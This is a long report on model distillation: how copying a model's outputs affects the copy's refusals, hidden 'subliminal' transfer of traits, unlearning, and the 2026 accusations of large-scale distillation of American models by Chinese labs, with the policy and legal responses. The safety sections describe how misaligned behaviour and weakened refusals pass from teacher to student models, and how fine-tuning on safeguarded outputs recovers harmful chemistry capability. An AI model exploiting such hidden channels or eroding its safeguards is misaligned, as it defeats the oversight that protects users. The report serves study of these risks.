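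| Test | Llama 3.3 | Student | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool for running code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests, though the differences were small except on the code test. The teacher, R1, was safer than the student on the first and third tests and much less safe on the second, so the student had not simply copied R1's habits. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.1 on the first test and at least 80 on the others, which suggests that a reasoning model can refuse far more than these models did.

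The results look different in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, compared all six students with instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes. On average, the students refused 59.4% of risky questions, compared with 60.7% for the instruction-tuned models, and 3.1% of their replies were harmful, compared with 5.6%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student, which had become less safe in English, refused slightly more often in Chinese than Llama 3.3 did and gave half as many harmful replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data helped a smaller Llama student, which had seen little Chinese before.

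The averages combine increases and decreases. A small maths model gave harmful replies to 15.8% of the questions, and its distilled counterpart to 7.1%. The instruction-tuned Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave no harmful replies, while their distilled counterparts gave them to 1.3% and 0.9% of the questions. The students seem to have ended up at similar, middling rates whether the comparison model gave many harmful replies or none. But this is not a clean before-and-after test, because DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student started from the base version and may not have refused harmful requests to begin with.

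The same problem affects *Safety Tax* (2025), which reports that a harmfulness score rose from 16.7 for an instruction-tuned Qwen model to 60.4 after reasoning training. The comparison includes DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student.

### Copies whose developers never added safeguards

Developers can do safety training after distillation. Zhang and colleagues did this for R1 and all six students, using about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning traces. The refusal rate rose by 18.4 points and the share of harmful replies fell by 1.5 points, without a notable loss in maths, science or coding. Developers can also build caution into the distillation data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on traces written with safety in mind were much harder to get harmful answers from than students trained on ordinary traces,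 while their reasoning was largely unaffected.

*Safety Tax*, however, reports that teaching two reasoning models to refuse directly lowered reasoning accuracy by about 15 points in each. The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who kept reasoning examples in the mix to protect that ability. Either way, adding refusals takes extra work, and a developer in a hurry may skip it.

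A copy may refuse few requests because its training data lacked refusals, fine-tuning weakened its existing safeguards, its base model never had any, or its developer chose not to add them. Only a comparison with the exact starting model can show that distillation caused a loss of safeguards. Weak safeguards are also poor evidence that a model is a copy. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 failed on all 50 harmful prompts, yet by DeepSeek's account R1 got its reasoning ability mainly from reinforcement learning.

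Anthropic's warning therefore reasonably describes what happens by default, but it is too strong if it means that a distilled copy cannot be made safe. How safe a released copy is depends largely on what its developer does after distillation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's refusals are visible in its answers when someone asks the right question. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that student models could also acquire traits that were not visible in the training data. They called this subliminal learning.

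*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up used by Cloud and colleagues. They give a teacher model a trait, for example by prompting it to be obsessed with cats, and ask it to continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model only on these sequences, which contain no mention of cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often, sometimes with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. They found that misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

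The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models that started from separate random weights. They also proved a theorem that explains why the shared start matters. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains on the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions, whatever the outputs are about. The conditions include small changes to the weights, so the theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not how much of a trait the student acquires.

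A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a hidden trait can be copied. Suppose it answers a "numbers" question with a + b and a "favourite animal" question with a alone. Teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1. Training the teacher on animals raises its a to 1.1, so its answer to the numbers question rises from 2 to 2.1. If the student trains only on the teacher's answer to the numbers question, gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, to 1.05. Its animal answer is now 1.05, halfway to the teacher's 1.1, although it never trained on an animal question.

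Another student starts with a = 0 and b = 3. Its answer to the numbers question is 3, so training lowers each weight by 0.45 to bring that answer down to the teacher's 2.1. Its animal answer falls from 0 to −0.45, whereas the teacher's had risen. Both students now match the teacher on numbers, but only the one that began with the teacher's starting weights has moved towards it on animals.

Someone copying a closed model usually starts from a different base model, like the second student, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that the teacher's hidden traits will transfer, whether they are dangerous or protective. It does give a reason if a company fine-tunes a public model and the copier starts from the same one.

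Tang and colleagues tested how strict this condition is. They gave small open-weight models a preference for an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained other models on the numbers. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% of students beat every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points. In a second family, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they differed in starting weights and pretraining text.

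Hidden traits can thus transfer without a shared start, but the effect was then usually small. The largest exception reached 61 points, in Pythia, though the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also made the students worse at language. All the traits were simple preferences for animals, trees or colours.

The result was different when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which a text-only copier doesn't get. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's starting point had no consistent advantage.

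König and colleagues showed that a safety trait can pass between matching models in the same way. They weakened their teachers' refusals to different degrees, then trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The most compromised Llama teacher complied with 97% of harmful requests and its student with 33%. For Qwen, the figures were 92% and 60%. Slightly weakening the Llama teacher's refusals had almost no effect on its student, while the Qwen students' refusals weakened steadily as their teacher's did.

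### Traits that pass through ordinary answers

Real copiers collect worked solutions, which carry more of the teacher's habits than lists of numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when avoiding it would conflict with a business goal, and another to avoid the harm. On a benchmark of such conflicts, the first avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the second 56.3%. Both versions then answered ordinary science and knowledge questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly, and trained students with different base models on the answers.

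The students' choices followed their teachers'. A student from IBM's Granite family avoided harm 28.1% of the time after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and 51.5% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. For a small Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 31.0% and 58.7%. The effect was weaker with a Mistral model as the teacher, and the Granite students barely differed from each other.

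Part of the signal came from a small number of words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) credits earlier researchers with finding that hidden traits depend on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different words. In Tang and Yen's data, these were about 2% of positions, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding them from the loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, but the Qwen gap only from 27.7 to 19.6. The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the answers.

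These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough for transfer but not that it is necessary. They show that a copy can inherit some of its teacher's caution about risks to people, or lack of it, from correct answers to harmless questions. However, on two benchmarks of harmful requests, the students' refusals showed no consistent pattern according to which teacher they had learned from.

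### Skills that a teacher no longer shows

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student can recover a skill from its teacher's other outputs when the teacher has the skill but never shows it. They used unlearning, which trains a model to stop showing a particular skill. Unlearning usually hides a skill without erasing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

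Lee and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then applied unlearning to its Korean ability. In a second experiment, they applied unlearning to multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract. They trained student models with random starting weights to match the outputs of these teacher models. They then fine-tuned the teachers and students on the unlearned skill and measured how fast it returned.

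The teachers relearned the skill quickly. The students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it in pretraining. The students' resistance to relearning was weaker when the unlearning had been poor. One method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and its student relearned faster.

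In a further control, Lee and colleagues trained the original model, which still had the skill, to match the outputs of a model that had never had it. The two models' answers became almost indistinguishable, but the original model relearned the skill rapidly, while a student with random weights, trained on the same outputs, did not. The skill had survived in the original model's weights and was not passed on through the outputs, even though these students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

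This suggests that whatever never appears in a teacher's outputs is hard to copy. But Lee and colleagues trained their student models from scratch, whereas a real copier would start with a base model trained on much of the public internet, which may already have part of the skill. The models in the study were also tiny by current standards.

Refusal training does not remove a skill in this way. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful chemistry capability between it and an unrestricted frontier model.

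## 2026: accusations of industrial-scale copying and the government response

Until 2026, the public case that Chinese companies had copied American models through their APIs consisted of a few remarks by OpenAI about DeepSeek and a news report about Microsoft. During 2026 the accusers published numbers and named more companies, and the US government joined them. Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence, because it comes from the companies that sell the models or from agencies that have not released the underlying records.

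### February: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

On 23 February, Anthropic made the most detailed accusation. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three would have been breaking its rules even if they had never trained a model on the answers.

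The table gives Anthropic's account of each campaign. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
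| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the company that had caused the most alarm, accounts for less than 1%.

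Most of the experiments so far have involved imitation, but the grading requests use the teacher differently. The copier's own model writes an answer, Claude marks it against a list of criteria, and the mark becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. The student never trains on Claude's prose. Text-only access is enough for this because a mark is a short piece of text. A one-word verdict and a long worked solution each count as one exchange.

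Anthropic published little evidence that others could test. It said it had identified all three companies with high confidence and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms, but it released no logs or account records. The one example prompt it published approximates the real ones and asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that such a prompt looks harmless on its own, but said it recognized the campaigns because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

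A pattern like that is good evidence that somebody was collecting training data, but weaker evidence of who it was. It also doesn't show which model the data went into, because a provider can't see what happens to its answers after sending them. The MiniMax case comes closest to providing that missing evidence. Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

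Anthropic also used the report to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. It wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that those advances were therefore not evidence that the restrictions had failed. It gave no measurement of how large that part was.

The same month, OpenAI wrote to the U.S. House select committee on China, describing evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American labs (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security's March article *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the letter also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. None of the quoted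 passages includes a number of queries. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported similar attempts on its Gemini models and said they had increased over the previous year. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that one of these involved 100,000 queries, fewer than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

In an early reply, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

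### April: a memorandum and a bill

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he accused actors based mostly in China of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through proxy accounts. The memorandum named no companies and, like the February disclosures, included no records.

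According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, though they let their makers offer similar models at a lower price. News coverage of the "theft" often left this concession out. He also argued that companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should not have much confidence in the result. His description fits the 2023 imitation models well, but it fits DeepSeek's students less well, since they came within a few points of their teacher in mathematics.

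He also said that the campaigns let foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. In experiments on safeguards, however, refusals often weaken unintentionally during training on harmless examples.

In the memorandum, the White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren thought these steps reasonable but weak, and compared them with those that had failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He would have added tighter chip export controls, and suspected that the White House left them out because President Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping.

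The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

Congress was working on a bill at the same time. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model, if the querying meets at least one of three conditions:

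- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the querying from signs such as its volume, its focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and how closely its timing matches another model's development. Anthropic had listed similar signs in February.

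The third condition makes the definition very wide, since it requires no false identity and no minimum number of queries. If a German university paid for an account in its own name, collected 5,000 answers and fine-tuned a small model on them against the provider's terms, that would be a model extraction attack. As introduced, the bill would also make the university an "entity of concern", because the term covers any foreign person or organisation that carries out such an attack. An American university that did the same would not be one.

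The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers existing law inadequate and the bill a good way to address the copying, but it objects that the bill's definition relies too heavily on terms of service.

The bill wouldn't automatically punish the German university. The State Department would have 180 days to identify entities of concern that had carried out attacks or sold access to fraudulent accounts, and Congress would get a report 30 days later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would also publish a list of attackers, and officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The president could freeze the attackers' assets but would not have to.

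The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill (2026), which lists the full House vote as pending. The text reappeared in June as an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026).

### June and July: Alibaba and Kimi K3

Late in June, Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of copying Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* reports that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. The total was well above the combined figure for the three companies in February. Anthropic said the operators were affiliated with Alibaba and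 its Qwen lab, and called the campaign the largest known distillation attack against it.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was a common way of compressing models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. His remarks criticize Anthropic's motives but don't address whether Alibaba's staff ran the accounts.

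At the time, the US administration was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the additions (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Asked about the pause, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian urged Washington to stop politicising trade and technology (Global Times, 2026, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*). The Pentagon did add Alibaba to its separate list of Chinese military companies that month (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*).

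The administration's tone hardened in July over Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model that was cheaper to use than its American rivals and attracting American customers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns.

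The officials' statements, as Axios reports them, included no account data and no dates. Dates matter because a student model can only learn from answers its developer collected before training ended. Anthropic later attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May through July. K3 was released before that period ended, so some of those exchanges came too late to affect it, and the total doesn't separate Fable 5 from older and cheaper Claude models. The accusation could still be true, since a few weeks is long enough to collect many answers and fine-tune on them. But the figures published so far aren't enough to determine how much of K3 came from Fable 5.

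Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly found that K3 was significantly worse at cyberattacks than other frontier models. So if Moonshot did copy Fable 5, the copying had not brought K3 level with the best models in that area. The test doesn't show whether Moonshot copied other skills.

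China responded by accusing American companies of the same practice, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported on 27 July. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported the government's call to stop politicising technology and trade. The Ministry of Commerce said many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry's claim is very likely true, but the two cases are not equivalent. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and R1's licence lets anyone train on its outputs, whereas American providers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

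American and Chinese officials also discussed the issue privately that month in Chengdu. The Americans warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. These details come from anonymous sources in a Reuters article, which AsiaOne republished in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

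### September: the joint advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on what the NSA's announcement calls "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese AI companies. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models across millions of exchanges. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

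The claims about individual companies are specific. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest summary:

| Company | American models named include | Use alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7 to Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | Training Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 |
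| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and agent skills in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude models, Gemini | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Claude models, GPT-5 variants | Coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The dates in the first row don't fit together. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all came out later, so they can't have contributed to the original version of either model. The claim could still hold for the GPT-4 variants, or for the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published during 2025. Both of these claims are narrower than saying that copying Claude and GPT-5 explains the models that shocked investors in January 2025.

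The agencies also criticized the best-known figure in the dispute, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, as "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. The figure is incomplete, and DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already said that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. SecureWorld notes that the agencies relied on DeepSeek's own numbers and didn't produce an independent account of the costs. Without an estimate of what the missing data was worth, readers can't tell whether the true figure would be slightly or vastly higher.

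The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers this as an inference and presents no direct evidence of state direction.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for China's embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain, in the Global Times, that the advisory contains no evidence. That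 is too strong, since the advisory names particular companies, models and uses, but these remain assertions until somebody publishes the records behind them.

Anthropic released new figures the same month. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), a French news report, counts five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the breakdown. The last column shows daily averages, calculated by dividing exchanges by days, because Anthropic counted over periods of very different lengths.

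| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total overlaps with the 28.8 million from June, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. The number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek over fourteen days in July was about 80 times the number Anthropic had attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have sharply increased its use of Claude, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, but the figures alone don't show which.

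Anthropic also listed Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that the agencies left out. The agencies named StepFun and MiniMax, which are missing from this breakdown. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic counted seven labs in all. According to Begeek, one campaign that Anthropic linked to Moonshot used Claude to analyse images from surveillance cameras. If so, some of the traffic involved sensitive work as well as the usual coding and reasoning.

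### November: the Reuters documents

All the evidence so far came from the accusers. Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings on 17 November. These documents are public, and many of their authors openly describe what they did with American models.

One of the papers is *O1 Replication Journey*, the 2024 project that trained a Qwen model on o1's solutions. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then training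 a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

The documents show that Chinese researchers routinely train on American models' outputs. The Alibaba paper is better proof that Alibaba did so in at least one project than anything Anthropic has published. None of the documents shows fraudulent accounts or campaigns of millions of queries. The work they describe resembles what Stanford did with Alpaca in 2023, when few people called it theft.

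Reuters also looked for instructions from Beijing and found only general encouragement. Chinese government documents promote distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, including in a manufacturing policy that eight agencies issued in January, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. This is more consistent with the agencies' wording about awareness than with a centrally run operation.

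### What the law forbids

Terms of service are the clearest rule against unauthorised distillation. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. Violating these terms is a breach of contract, but the contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. The provider must first prove who was behind an account opened under a false name, then find a court that can make the company pay.

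American providers have therefore looked for stronger claims. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Sokhansanj (2026) reviews these claims and finds most of them weak.

Copyright gives the labs little protection against distillation. A distiller never sees the model's code and so can't copy it. The model's answers are protected only if a human contributed enough to writing them, and the model's owner usually didn't. If the law made a provider the owner of every answer, the provider could control what customers do with text it didn't write. Patents are no more useful, since training on answers doesn't by itself use a patented method, and the labs haven't claimed that it does.

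Trade-secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Providers keep their weights secret, but they sell answers to anyone with an account. Their best argument is that a distiller who uses thousands of coordinated accounts learns things that no ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed against a defendant who had scraped a huge number of public insurance quotes and so acquired much of the database behind them. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to distillation, because the case also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

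He concedes that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning or its token probabilities, but says there is no evidence of that. This is the weakest step in his argument. Anthropic had already said in February that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and in September the agencies alleged similar attempts by DeepSeek. Nobody has published proof that the attempts succeeded, but whether they did would probably matter to a court.

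The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, looks more promising to him. A distiller uses ordinary accounts and does not break into anything, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under that law. The Court asked whether a person had reached parts of a system that were closed to them, not why they did so. But a distiller who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut off its access may well meet that test. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to get past the login of a public state website.

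On this analysis, collecting the same 10,000 answers could be a breach of contract if a company used its own name, and a crime if it used false accounts after a ban. Just Security's March article also describes the hacking law as a more direct fit than trade-secret charges, but says American prosecutors could hardly enforce an indictment against someone in China.

### The word "attack"

Much of the public argument has been about the word "attack". Security researchers have long used it for any technique that extracts something a system's designer meant to protect, and Tramèr and colleagues used it in 2016 for copying models they had trained themselves. The word implies no wrongdoing in that setting, but it does in a government advisory. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce complained that distillation is a neutral practice, also common among American companies, and that Washington was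 smearing it by calling it an attack.

American officials accept some forms of distillation. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and he criticized only large-scale, covert campaigns aimed at proprietary technology. He condemned the way companies obtained the answers. The term "distillation attack" emphasizes the training method, which few people object to, and leaves out the fraud.

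The word "theft" is similarly misleading. A distiller never enters the provider's internal systems, and the provider still has its model afterwards. Yet the Washington Examiner, for instance, described NSTM-4 as accusing foreign entities of breaking into American networks to extract models. Sokhansanj therefore wants officials to drop the word and pursue fraudulent access.

H.R. 8283 departs from Kratsios's distinction because its third condition would count a small, open breach of terms as an attack, and he seemed willing to leave such cases alone.

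### Sanctions or narrower measures

The case for sanctions starts from incentives. Just Security's March article argues that detection by the labs is only triage, because a banned account costs the copier almost nothing to replace while the answers are valuable. Only a government can make the copying expensive. The article proposes three phases, each with stated conditions for relief:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests, a much easier standard to meet than any of the private claims.
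2. The president declares an emergency over the taking of AI capabilities and uses emergency economic powers to bar American cloud companies from selling the listed firms computing power for training. The government could also sanction individual researchers and the services that resell access.
3. If the companies don't change their conduct, the government freezes all their assets within its reach.

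The main justification is that capabilities taken from an American model might end up in weapons or surveillance, since researchers have documented dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. American labs have been accused of hypocrisy because they trained on material scraped from the internet, often against its owners' wishes. The article responds that those owners can sue the labs in American courts, and that the government's security interest doesn't depend on whether the labs have behaved well.

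The article warns that China could restrict exports of rare earths, for which the United States has few alternatives, and that blacklisted Chinese companies have in the past set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue operating. Its April sequel adds that American firms with products built on open-weight Chinese models would face hard questions if Washington sanctioned the developers.

Sokhansanj would start smaller. He wants the government to share information about fraudulent accounts, assure competing labs that antitrust law allows them to share it too, and bring hacking cases where the facts support them. Just Security also supports the first two steps, so the two disagree mostly about what to add. Sokhansanj accepts sanctions as a possible foreign-policy tool but doubts that they would stop distillation. He is most worried that anger at Chinese labs will produce a new property right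 in model outputs, which American labs could then use against everyone else. These labs built their models on public writing, published research and open-source software, and he thinks that letting them forbid others to learn from those models would concentrate power further.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the Interconnects newsletter, is a prominent voice on the same side. He has written that distillation helps developers train smaller models, which are often open-weight. A rule aimed at Moonshot that treats any breach of terms as an attack would also put these developers' ordinary methods under suspicion. During his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

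Sokhansanj argued in July that the threat might be exaggerated, noting that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. But DeepSeek had released its V4 model by the spring, so the July exchanges can't explain how it became strong.

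By November, the sanctions threatened in July had not been imposed. The Commerce Department did add an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore to the Entity List, but over the suspected diversion of advanced chips, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*.

Both camps admit that the evidence is incomplete. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a distillation campaign yields, and that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese lab. Sokhansanj wants the government's AI testing centre to find out before Congress passes anything stronger. But one official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better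 engineering, algorithms and data.

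## How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

The American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while people in the AsiaOne article call it one factor among several. Both views may be partly right, because distillation can save a developer computing power, give it a skill sooner, or replace training data it can't buy, and a large effect on one doesn't imply a large effect on the others.

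Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the saving in computing power from distillation is probably several-fold but probably not tenfold. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation mainly gets a model started on a new skill and matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) and visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, thinks some independent labs depend on distillation because they are short of good data.

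### Counting the tokens

In February, Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Interconnects supposed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a range of

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

to

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens.

Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data. The amount of data allegedly obtained was 8 to 20 times as large, and 38 to 95 times as large as the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Lambert judged that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

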